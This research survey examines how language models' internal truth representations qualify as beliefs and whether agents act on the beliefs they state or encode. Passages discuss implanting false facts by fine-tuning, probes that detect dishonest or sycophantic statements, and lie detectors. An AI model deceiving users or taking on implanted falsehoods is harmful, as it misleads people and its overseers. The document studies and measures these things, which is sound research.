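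*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for treating a language model's internal representation of truth as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they can't measure its beliefs the way economists measure people's, by paying for accuracy. Under the Brier rule, for example, someone who reports a probability x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the event happens and 1 − x² if it doesn't, so they expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they really believe. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it, but researchers can read and change all of its activations, which they can't do with a person.

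### Accuracy and coherence

A representation is accurate if what a probe decodes from it is mostly correct on questions the model should be able to answer. For yes-or-no beliefs, researchers count the correct answers, and for degrees of belief they use a measure such as the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. They considered requiring instead that its beliefs be reasonable given its training text, but this is much harder to check.

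The test questions need settled answers, and on such questions truth coincides with many other properties, such as being both true and easy to verify online. A state that encoded this property instead of truth would score as well as a belief. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that separated true from false statements well, but their statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) finds that the failure depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on simple affirmative facts got negated facts almost perfectly backwards, while in the middle layers it worked on both. We would expect this if the early layers encoded whether "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together, regardless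 of the word "not".

Coherence requires the decoded beliefs to be consistent with one another. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation should add up to 1, and rewording a sentence should not change its probability. The same probe must also work on logical combinations, such as two sentences joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities of "even" and "odd" should still add up to 1.

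A record of what is true in a novel could be perfectly coherent without being a belief about the real world. Herrmann and Levinstein make the same point about a record of what is true in any possible world. They had earlier found that a probing method by Burns and colleagues, which relied mainly on coherence, was fragile.

Accuracy and coherence together are not enough for an internal state to count as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein use the property "true and easily verifiable" as a counterexample to each criterion separately, but it can also satisfy both at once. Suppose a test set contains only easily checked sentences and their negations. Exactly one sentence in each pair is both true and easy to verify, so the property matches truth perfectly on this set. A wider test set could distinguish the two by including "the number of stars is even" and its negation, because one of them is true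 but neither is easy to verify.

But other properties would also pass the wider test. For example, a model might keep a record of what a careful expert would think, because experts wrote much of its training text. This record could be accurate and coherent on every topic, yet the model might use it only to imitate experts. To find out, researchers would have to examine how the model uses the record.

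### Uniformity, and how far truth probes generalise

A representation is uniform if the same method decodes it on every topic. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. Without it, researchers could not read a model's beliefs on questions whose answers they don't know.

The evidence on uniformity is mixed. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred between factual recall tasks, but that the truth directions in different domains were nearly perpendicular. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) replies that a failed transfer doesn't show that a general direction is missing, because a probe trained in one domain may pick up a mixture of general and domain-specific directions.

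Honesty probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B in any one of five domains (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well in the other four. They nearly failed in two other domains, where the model changed its answer to agree with a user or was instructed to play a dishonest person. In those two, a probe ranked a randomly chosen honest statement above a dishonest one about 55% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Yet a single probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so the model does have some general direction that separates honest statements from dishonest ones.

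That direction may encode what is correct in the context at hand rather than what is true in the real world. The probes classify "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true, just as they do a correct statement of water's boiling point, which suggests this reading. The low scores for agreeing with users may also partly reflect changes of mind rather than lies. Ying and colleagues count the model's original answer as its real belief and the changed answer as a lie, but the imaginary users claimed expertise, such as a doctorate in mathematics, and an expert's opinion is evidence.

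The general direction also seems to meet the criterion of uniformity without being a belief. In a smaller Llama model, Ying and colleagues pushed activations along various truth directions and measured the log-probability of correct answers minus that of wrong ones. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects are small and the test covered only factual questions, but the results fit their suggestion that the general direction is a sum of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence what the model writes.

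### Use

The criterion of use requires the model to use the representation as an agent would use a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends taking an umbrella on a rainy day. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should give worse advice, such as taking a newspaper. In a simpler test in 2023, Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, altered the supposed truth representation, and checked whether the answers changed.

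A state that only encodes the next word to write, "true" or "false", would pass the simpler test but fail the umbrella test, because changing it would not affect the advice. The umbrella test is hard to extend to other cases because the effect a belief should have depends on the model's goal. For example, having more true beliefs makes an honest model more informative, but it makes a deceptive model better at lying.

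None of the four criteria requires update consistency. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss how beliefs should change over time but leave the matter open, partly because the methods for measuring it are immature. A state could therefore meet all four criteria and still respond wrongly to new evidence.

### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

Herrmann and Levinstein hold that the less coherent a state is, the less it is like a belief. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) treat coherence as a norm that a believer can break, so a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational. The norm doesn't apply to a toaster, which is therefore arational.

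Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text is generally arational too. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a purely predictive model are supposed to help predict text, so a false state that does this well isn't defective and therefore isn't a belief. Since the training text contradicts itself, there is also no reason to expect a model trained to predict it to be coherent. The states can gain a new purpose through further training that rewards truthfulness, through perception, or through training text selected for its truth. They conclude that such models can have beliefs, and that these beliefs ought to be coherent.

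Herrmann and Levinstein deny that we can infer what a system's states do from its training objective. They note that natural selection favoured reproduction, yet people track the truth in many matters as a by-product. A defender of Hofweber and colleagues could answer that human perception acquired the function of being accurate. But a model's picture of the world might acquire the same function when its accuracy improves the model's predictions. Hofweber and colleagues also admit that their own remedy has a problem, since human raters reward what they believe to be true, whether or not it is.

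To apply norms about probability, they need a way to measure how strongly a model believes a sentence p. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and define

credence in p = Pr(assent) ÷ [Pr(assent) + Pr(dissent)]

If the model gives 54% of its probability to "yes" and its equivalents, 6% to "no" and its equivalents, and 40% to evasive answers, its credence in p is 0.9. The definition doesn't require the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, but Hofweber and colleagues hold that they should for a model that aims at truth.

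Their reason is an argument James Joyce published in 1998. Suppose the credences are 0.9 in p and 0.4 in not-p. The sum of their squared errors is 0.17 if p is true and 1.17 if p is false. Credences of 0.75 and 0.25 give 0.125 and 1.125, so they are closer to the truth whether p is true or false. Joyce proved that credences that break the laws of probability can always be improved in this way.

A model may give incoherent answers because it is irrational or because it has learned incoherent training text well. Hofweber and colleagues suggest telling these explanations apart by training a model from scratch on text whose coherence researchers control. They also think Bayesian updating does not yet apply to language models, because it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system without perception. This seems too strict for an agent that runs a program and reads the result.

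### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) attribute a belief to a model to the extent that it consistently behaves as if it had that belief, without reference to its internal representations. They gave models sets of three related claims, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". Among the cases where a model accepted the first two claims, they measured coherence as the share in which it also accepted the third. Claude Instant 1.2 was the most accurate and coherent of the models they tested, and model size was only loosely related to either score.

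Ward and colleagues acknowledge that answering questions is a narrow kind of behaviour. If only answers counted, a model that always told the same lie would count as believing it. A behaviourist can handle some of these cases by considering decisions as well as answers, as in the study that fitted one number to the answers to 16 prompts.

| View | Evidence that a model believes p | What a consistent liar believes |
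|---|---|---|
| Herrmann and Levinstein | An internal representation that marks p as true and does well on all four criteria | Whatever that representation marks as true |
| Hofweber and colleagues | Training that gives the model's states the aim of truth, plus a high probability of assenting to p | Their definition of credence doesn't cover lying |
| Ward and colleagues | Answers that consistently agree with p | The lie, unless its other behaviour points elsewhere |

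### Beliefs implanted by training

Researchers can test these ideas on beliefs they have put into a model. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared persuasive prompts, direct edits to the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

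They then tested whether the belief showed up in tasks that didn't mention it, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also told the model that it had learned something false, and had a second model argue against the belief for four turns.

Direct edits did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the false fact but often gave it up when challenged. Models fine-tuned on documents usually kept it, unless it contradicted basic knowledge. One model, taught that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Testing only whether the model used the law would have given the wrong impression that it believed the law.

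Standard truth probes classified most of the false facts as true in both the prompted and the fine-tuned models, so they failed to distinguish a belief that survives an argument from one that doesn't. Slocum and colleagues then used an 8-billion-parameter model to train stricter probes to tell implanted falsehoods from truths. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Detecting a falsehood with a probe doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. One such probe responded partly to how normal a statement seemed, and the invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise.

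### States that a model can report

None of the four criteria requires a model to be able to report its belief. Researchers at Anthropic examined what distinguishes reportable states in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. For each layer ℓ, they calculated how a small change in the activations h at position t would alter the final layer at that position and every later one. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

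J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and passing the result through the model's output layer gives a list of words that the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later. Averaging J_ℓ over prompts removes effects specific to one prompt. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the list included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

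The researchers found that the model can do more with these representations than with others. It can name them, call them up when instructed, reason with them and apply them to different tasks. When the researchers suppressed them, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex internal reasoning. The researchers also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even in conversations without interruptions, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. This is good evidence that the model uses the same states for reporting and for reasoning.

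The method returns a list of words, but a belief is closer to a sentence. The word "tiger" could be active whether a model thinks the tiger is on the left, doubts it, or has just read a question about tigers. The list doesn't distinguish these cases or include a probability. It may also miss a belief entirely, since the model does much of its processing outside this set of words, and a state there could still affect what the model does.

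### Whose belief is it?

A language model playing Aristotle will answer that the Earth does not orbit the Sun, and in the next conversation the same model will answer that it does. This is self-contradiction if the model is the believer, but not if each character is a separate believer. A test of coherence therefore depends on which answers the researcher attributes to the same believer.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, review what might hold a language model's beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model itself, meaning the function that its weights define, because it is abstract, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently in different contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because one server can handle many conversations at once and one conversation can pass between servers.

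A more promising candidate for the believer is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation. This would explain why a model can know a user's name in one conversation and not in another. But if the company switches models halfway through a conversation, this view implies that the user has talked to two believers. Chalmers prefers to count the whole conversation as one believer, which he calls a thread.

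The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that no believer lasts through a conversation, because successive steps share little more than a transcript and similar weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention carries much richer information forward. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate signals (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 earlier positions). But the model could recompute all those signals from the transcript and the weights, so they matter only if a believer's identity depends on how information travels, and not just on what information is available.

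Beckmann and Butlin also propose two views based on personas. As *This Is So Claude!* (2026) explains them, one view treats a stretch of conversation under a single persona as a candidate mind, and the other view groups together all such stretches across conversations with the same model. Both require personas to occupy distinct and stable regions of the model's activations.

Role-play experiments suggest that a model can keep its own view while it speaks for someone else. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, 2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They scored false statements that the figures would have accepted on a scale where the average falsehood is 0 and the average truth is 1. Fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on answers in character raised the score by only 0.05, and the model defended the false claims 14% of the time when challenged.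 More thorough training, which included the character's descriptions of itself, raised the score by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62%.

Prompting a model to play a character also changed its truth representation little, whereas Slocum and colleagues found that persuasive prompts made a probe classify false statements as true. This may be because asserting a fact to a model differs from asking it to play someone who believes it. The Anthropic researchers found that a trained model's reportable states included "fictional" when it played another character, which is consistent with the model representing the character as a role.

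However, Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probes on modern truths, so the probes may miss a character's beliefs if the model encodes them separately. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's "default belief" as whatever the ordinary assistant persona says in each of five samples when it has no incentive to lie. Anything a role-played character says that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. This definition helps in building lie detectors, but it assumes that the assistant's belief is the one that matters.

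*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained to hold beliefs about themselves, which seemed to persist when the models took on other roles. Models trained to believe they were worthless were roughly 7 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own than models trained to believe they were worthy. Beliefs about being lovable had no clear effect on behaviour. Beliefs that persist across roles belong more naturally to the model than to any one persona. A belief about a user's name, which is lost when the conversation ends, is easier to attribute to the virtual instance. Beckmann and Butlin allow for both kinds of owner, since they think language models may host more than one kind of mind.

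## Whether language model agents act on the beliefs they state and encode

A language model moving through a maze can correctly answer that a wall blocks one direction and then choose that direction. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three such decisions by gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Such a belief fails the criterion of use, whether it belongs to the model or to one of its personas. Three research groups have measured how often language models act against their beliefs, and each used a different method to identify what the agent believes.

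### The belief-action gap

Let q(s) be the probability that the agent's belief gives to state s, and Q(s, a) the value to the agent of taking action a in that state. The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent loses by choosing a instead of the best action under its belief:

gap = maxₓ [ Σₛ q(s)Q(s, x) ] − Σₛ q(s)Q(s, a)

where x runs over all the actions. Even an agent with no gap may do worse than one that knows the state. Okcu and colleagues measure this loss separately:

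value of knowing the state = Σₛ q(s) maxₓ Q(s, x) − maxₓ [ Σₛ q(s)Q(s, x) ]

The two quantities add up to the expected regret, the average amount by which the chosen action falls short of the best action in each state.

In the tiger problem, suppose the agent has heard one growl on the left, believes the tiger is there with probability 0.85, and has one decision remaining. Its expected reward is −1 for listening, −6.5 for opening the right-hand door and −83.5 for opening the left-hand door. If it opens the right-hand door, its gap is −1 − (−6.5) = 5.5. An agent that knew where the tiger was would always earn 10, so knowing the state is worth 10 − (−1) = 11. The expected regret is therefore 5.5 + 11 = 16.5. A direct calculation gives the same result, because the agent has a 0.15 probability of opening the wrong door, which earns 110 less than the other door, and 0.15 × 110 = 16.5. If the agent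 listens instead, its gap is zero, but its expected regret is still 11 because it doesn't know the state.

The gap depends on which belief we attribute to the agent. If the agent wrongly takes growls to be 95% reliable, it expects to gain 4.5 by opening the door, so its gap is zero. A researcher who attributed the exact posterior to this agent would report a gap of 5.5 and wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored its belief. The same can happen if the researcher is wrong about how much the agent dislikes tigers.

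### A maze that the model can see

Okcu and colleagues tested a language model on a 9 × 9 grid where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At every step, the model received the whole map and was told whether it held the key. It wrote out its reasoning and then chose one of four directions. The researchers analysed 3,194 decisions from 200 attempts. For comparison, they also had the model choose a direction before writing any reasoning.

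They obtained the belief q from probes for the agent's position, the key and the door. To estimate values, they used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's values from its choices. They treated each state's value as a linear function of the model's activations, and assumed that the model is more likely to choose moves that lead to higher-value states. They fitted one set of values to the choices made before reasoning and another to those made after it.

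| | All decisions, before reasoning | All decisions, after | Held-out states, before | Held-out states, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of knowing the state | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 | 2.788 | 3.020 |

The held-out columns cover 762 decisions in states that the probes had not seen in training. The gap fell after reasoning in both sets, although the decoded belief became less precise. On held-out states, the probe's best guess at the agent's position was exactly right 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after, and within one cell 95.5% of the time before and 60.8% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes the model's actions more consistent with its beliefs but does not make its beliefs about its surroundings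 more precise.

Another possible explanation for the smaller gap is that the decoded belief became vaguer, which can shrink the gap even if the agent acts the same way. Suppose a prize worth 1 lies behind one of two doors, and an agent opens the right-hand one. If we decode a belief of 0.9 in "left", the gap is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and knowing the state is worth 0.1. If we decode 0.6 instead, the gap is only 0.2 and knowing the state is worth 0.4. The held-out results show a similar pattern. The gap fell by 0.117 while the value of knowing the state rose by 0.088, offsetting most of the fall.

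It is also unclear what a vague decoded belief means here. The model can see the entire map, so the exact posterior always puts probability 1 on a single state. When the researchers asked the model about neighbouring walls in 33 states chosen to study failures, its most common answer over ten attempts was right 97% of the time. The spread may therefore reflect what a probe can read from the last three tokens, rather than the model's uncertainty. The model doesn't need to store its position at those tokens, because it can look back at the map.

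The inferred values are a more serious problem. On held-out states, they predicted only 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, while guessing among the four directions would get 25%. If the values misdescribe what the model is trying to achieve, choices that fit its beliefs will appear to conflict with them. The values also fitted better after reasoning, which could lower the gap even if the model acted on its beliefs no more than before. Since the researchers fitted the two sets of values separately, the gaps of 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on the same scale. The gap still fell when the researchers changed how strongly they assumed choices follow values, but this does not show that the values were right.

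A control experiment suggests that the activations contained enough information for a better fit. In a different maze with four rooms, the same method predicted 45.4% of the model's own actions. When Okcu and colleagues replaced those actions with optimal ones and refitted the values, the method predicted 96.0% of them. So the model's own choices were hard to explain with values of this form. The model may often have acted against its preferences, but its choices were also partly random, because the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 0.7. Even without that randomness, choices alone would not determine a unique set of values.

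The three moves into walls are easier to interpret, because moving into a wall achieves nothing, whatever the model values. But three cases are too few to show how common the failure is. The researchers also asked about the walls in a separate run, so the model may have worked out the answer only when asked.

### Changing the text and changing the activations

Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the model's decisions by combining the map from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. The model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that belonged to the reasoning and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the one that belonged to the map, so the written reasoning had a strong effect on the action.

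Changing activations had much less effect. The researchers changed them at roughly the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where a readout could predict how decided the model was. The readout's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.771 with the true values, compared with 0.644 for predictions based on the length of the reasoning. Adding a direction associated with a chosen action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same size. Replacing a few dimensions with those from another decision never produced the intended action. Replacing all the activations at those tokens did so in 20.8% of cases.

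These results provide little evidence about whether the model uses its beliefs about the maze. The readout predicted how decided the model was, but not which action it preferred, and the edits did not target its belief about its position, the key or the door. The model could also have used the text before the window to recompute what the researchers had changed, as with other interchange interventions on language models. Okcu and colleagues therefore claim only that these particular edits gave little control over the action.

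### Playing against a hidden strategy

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, avoid having to infer values by using games with known payoffs. The games also hide something that the model has to work out:

- In a repeated game with two actions, A and B, the model plays an opponent who chooses each action with a fixed but unknown probability.
- In a poker game with three players and 20 cards, each player sees only their own card.
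- In The Chameleon, a word game, all the players but one know a secret word, and they give one-word clues to find out who doesn't know it.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b. They used linear probes to decode the hidden facts from each model's activations just before it chose an action, and they also asked the model about the same facts in words. The decoded beliefs were more accurate than the stated ones for four of the five hidden quantities. The exception was the secret word. They had no trained probe for it, so they compared the model's activations with its own representations of the candidate words.

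Sobotka and colleagues checked whether the probes were computing these quantities themselves by training equally simple predictors on the raw information in the prompt. These predictors did nearly as well as the probes only at predicting the opponent's strategy, which is little more than the share of rounds in which the opponent played A. They stayed near chance for quantities that require more calculation, such as the game's equilibrium, so the model seems to have done some of the inference for at least those quantities.

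They also tested update consistency. If the opponent is either a type that plays A with probability 0.8 or one that plays it with probability 0.4, every A should add ln 2, about 0.69, to the log-odds of the first type, however late in the game it comes. Llama's decoded belief changed by about the right amount in the early rounds but too little later. By the tenth round of the two-action game, the correlation between the decoded updates and the correct ones had fallen to less than half its initial value. This may be because the model tracks the opponent's average behaviour, which each new observation changes less as the game goes on, instead of adding up the evidence.

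### What the model could have won

The main evidence for a belief-action gap comes from 1,000 of the two-action games. Sobotka and colleagues calculated what the model would have earned by choosing the action with the highest expected payoff under its decoded belief. In about 95% of games, this was more than the model actually earned. Llama's own play covered 34.4% of the distance from random to optimal play. The best responses to its decoded belief would have covered 96.2% of the remaining distance, for a total of about 97.5%.

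However, not all of this loss comes from ignoring a belief about the opponent. In the paper's example prompt, B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on what the opponent does, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4, so the model should play B whatever it believes. When payoffs are random and independent, as they were here, one action is better whatever the opponent does in half of all games. Choosing the other action in such a game is a mistake, but it isn't evidence of how the model uses its beliefs.

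Some of the loss came from the models' preference for the letter A. Llama and the other models often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best response to the decoded belief, but the probability they gave B when B was the best response was lower and varied widely. They preferred the letter A even when the researchers changed the order of the options.

Writing the belief into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not consistently raise their payoffs. The models therefore seem to have trouble working out what to do with a belief, beyond any failure to pass it on to the part that chooses actions. The prompt told them to answer with a single letter, so they could not write out calculations. The gap was smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, it largely disappeared in games with two actions but returned in games with three.

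### Has the probe found the right belief?

When Sobotka and colleagues pushed the activations along the probe's direction in the two-action game, the model's actions moved in about 70% of trials (chance was 50%) towards those it would take against such an opponent. In poker, the effect on gpt-oss-20b was close to chance. A critic could say that the probe had found only part of the representation that governs the model's actions, so the weak effect shows that the probe was incomplete rather than that the model failed to act on its belief.

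The researchers reply that later components of a transformer could have used whatever a linear probe can read, because every component begins by applying a linear map to the activations. If the representation that governs action leaves out some of this information, that omission is part of the gap. They add that the payoff comparison does not depend on changing the activations, and that the models also earned less than they would have by best responding to their stated beliefs.

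This reply is convincing as a claim about wasted information, but it doesn't show that the model held the decoded belief. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem thinks growls are only 65% reliable. If it has heard two more growls from the left than from the right and has one decision remaining, it believes "left" with probability 0.775. Under that belief, opening the right-hand door is worth −14.75, so the agent listens. A probe trained on the true posterior returns 0.970, under which opening the door is worth 6.7 and listening is worth 7.7 less. The agent has wasted information, but it has acted correctly on its own belief. The comparison with stated beliefs is less open to this objection because no probe sets their scale.

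In one case in the study, the models acted well even though their belief was hard to decode. Decoding was worst when the opponent's type could be identified only by deriving each type's strategy from its payoffs, yet the two larger models chose the best response more often there than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models responded directly to the opponent's past moves without working out the type. This can succeed, just as an agent in the tiger problem can ignore whether the tiger is asleep.

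### Training agents to wait for the evidence

In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), agents write down their beliefs before every action. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. An agent that has found a green cylinder under cup 1 and nothing under cup 3 should write "Possible: cups 2, 4" and lift another cup. Untrained models often wrote a line like this and then guessed.

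The simulator is programmed with the task's rules, so it can compute the exact posterior after every observation. Sin and colleagues use this posterior to define a teacher, which looks ahead to decide whether another observation is worth the delay. The agent's reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the teacher would take it. In the example, lifting cup 2 or cup 4 scores 0, while answering "cup 4" scores −7.42 even if the cylinder is there. A reward for correct answers would give a lucky guess full credit.

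Training affects the line in which the agent states its belief, even though the reward is not computed from that line. Training makes the whole of a well-rewarded turn more likely, including that line and the reasoning before it.

The researchers trained three vision-language models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on HiddenGames, a set of hidden-object games and puzzles. They tested the models on new games of the same kind and on two unfamiliar benchmarks, Pro-Worlds and RoboQuest. In Pro-Worlds, the agent explores a large picture through a small window. RoboQuest consists of household robot tasks. The researchers counted the evidence as sufficient once the most probable answer had a posterior probability of at least 0.95. RoboQuest has no exact posterior, so there they counted the evidence as sufficient once the agent had met all the requirements of the task.

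The critical turns are those where the evidence is insufficient and the agent's own belief line still names several answers. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, untrained models gave a final answer at 3% to 68% of these turns, compared with 0.1% to 2.2% for trained models. Trained models also had higher success rates in all nine combinations, by an average of 17.1 percentage points over untrained models that did not write a belief line. A standard method that rewarded only correct answers lowered success by an average of 1.0 percentage point.

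An agent could score perfectly on those turns by never answering, so this measure has to be read alongside the others. The trained agents answered with sufficient evidence in 51% of HiddenGames episodes, up from 8% before training, but they also ended 19% of the episodes without an answer, up from 7%. Almost all the unanswered episodes were in MineSweeper, where the agents kept taking steps that gave them no new information.

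### Acting on a belief and having the right one

Consistently better beliefs do not explain the trained agents' success. The table shows the percentage of turns on which the agent's line named exactly the answers that were still possible. For RoboQuest, language models judged the lines by a looser standard.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B, untrained | Qwen3.5-4B, trained | Qwen3-VL-4B, untrained | Qwen3-VL-4B, trained | Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | Qwen3-VL-8B, trained |
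|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenGames | 47.8 | 60.3 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Pro-Worlds | 82.4 | 75.0 | 77.1 | 69.3 | 75.7 | 70.8 |
| RoboQuest | 83.8 | 84.2 | 72.0 | 77.9 | 73.7 | 85.9 |

These averages don't show that training improved the agents' lines, because the trained agents keep going for longer and so face later, often harder situations that the untrained agents rarely reach. When Sin and colleagues compared them in the same situations, with several answers still possible, the trained agents' lines were exact more often for every model and group of tasks. On the tabletop tasks, which include the cups, the share of exact lines for Qwen3-VL-4B rose from 45.8% to 85.3%. The researchers estimate that acting on the line accounts for 53% to 83% of the fall in early answers on these tasks, and that the rest comes from a drop in how often the lines settle on one answer too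 early.

A further experiment made the agent's stated beliefs more accurate but did not improve its results. The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-4B twice on the same smaller set of examples, first rewarding only actions and then also rewarding accurate belief lines. The added reward raised the share of exact belief lines from 39% to 57% on HiddenGames and from 60% to 82% on Pro-Worlds. The success rate on HiddenGames was nearly the same in both runs (35.3% and 35.9%). It fell by 2.2 percentage points on Pro-Worlds, to 21.7%, and by 9.7 points on RoboQuest, to 45.8%. When the researchers rewarded only the belief line, the agent did no better than the untrained model on any benchmark.

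In the tiger problem too, whether an agent acts consistently with its belief is separate from whether that belief is accurate. Suppose that after one left growl, one agent has the accurate belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and another has an inaccurate belief of 0.95. Both open the right-hand door and lose 5.5 on average compared with listening. Only the first has a belief-action gap, because the second's choice is consistent with its belief. The first agent would therefore benefit from using its belief better, but the second needs a more accurate belief.

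Training that closes the gap between an agent's stated beliefs and its actions can leave the agent acting on mistaken beliefs. When the line stating an agent's belief named a single answer and the agent then answered, it gave that answer at least 96% of the time in every combination of model and benchmark, before and after training. On the tabletop tasks, the single answer in a trained agent's last line was correct 57% of the time overall and only 70% of the time when the evidence was sufficient. Across all the benchmarks, wrong answers given with sufficient evidence rose from 2–4% of episodes before training to 10–15% after it. The trained agents gathered enough evidence more often, but they sometimes misread it.

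It is less certain that the written line itself guides the action. On the tabletop tasks, once the line named a single answer, the trained agents answered on 78.5% of turns when the evidence was insufficient and 78.6% when it was sufficient. We would expect these figures to differ if the agents judged the evidence separately when choosing an action. Their similarity suggests that the action follows the line, or that both follow from the reasoning written before them. Editing the line just before the agent acts would distinguish between these explanations.

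### What the three designs can establish

| | Okcu and colleagues | Sobotka and colleagues | Sin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the belief | Probes | Probes and the model's answers | A line written before each action |
| Source of the values | Inferred from the model's choices | Payoffs given in the prompt | An instruction to answer only when the evidence identifies the answer |
| What the result establishes | The actions fit the decoded state and inferred values poorly | The model had information that could have earned it more | The agent answers while its own line leaves several answers open |
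| Main alternative explanation | The inferred values are wrong | The model holds a different belief from the decoded one | The line does not express the belief behind the action |

The maze study can find a gap at any step without telling the agent what to value, but it has to estimate both the belief and the values, and an error in either estimate looks like a gap. In the strategic games, the payoffs are known, so researchers don't have to estimate the values. This makes the games the best of the three designs for measuring how much payoff an agent loses by not using its information, especially if researchers restrict the comparison to games in which the best action depends on the opponent.

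Sin and colleagues need neither a probe nor inferred values, so their design gives the clearest cases of an agent acting against what it has written. Theirs is also the only one of the three studies that trains the agent to behave differently, which shows that much of the inconsistency can be removed. But a list of possible answers doesn't record how probable the agent considers each one. An agent that writes "cups 2, 4" might give cup 4 a probability of 0.5 or 0.99, and guessing would be much more reasonable in the second case. The exact posterior shows that 0.99 would be unjustified, but the agent might still hold that belief.

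### When does the model decide?

If a model settles on an action before it finishes reasoning, the reasoning that follows may be a poor guide to why it acted. To measure when the model settled on an action, Okcu and colleagues interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points in 1,276 decisions and made it choose a direction at once. They define commitment as the earliest point after which this forced choice never changes. On average, the model changed its preferred direction six times before commitment, and the median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning.

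In 753 decisions, the researchers also found a sentence that announced the final choice. The forced choice had settled before that sentence in 99.87% of these cases, with a median lead of 523 tokens. This is partly a result of the definition, since only a concluding sentence counted as an announcement, and models usually write those late. A more informative result is that only 37% of decisions had settled before the reasoning first mentioned any direction as a possible move. In most cases, then, the model had already started writing about its options when its preference settled.

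The model rarely corrected a belief when it changed its preferred direction. The researchers asked it about the four neighbouring walls, the key and the door at many points in its reasoning. Only 14 of the 682 changes in preferred direction coincided with an answer becoming right or wrong. This is less surprising given that the model can see the maze and mainly has to find a route. It can change its mind about the route without changing any belief about the nearest walls.

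Other evidence from 2026 suggests that when a model decides depends on the task. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would call an external tool. In some cases, the probes succeeded before the model had written any reasoning. Such a probe might only detect that a request obviously needs a tool, but the researchers also shifted the model's activations along the direction they had found. This reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the model's reasoning often justified the new choice.

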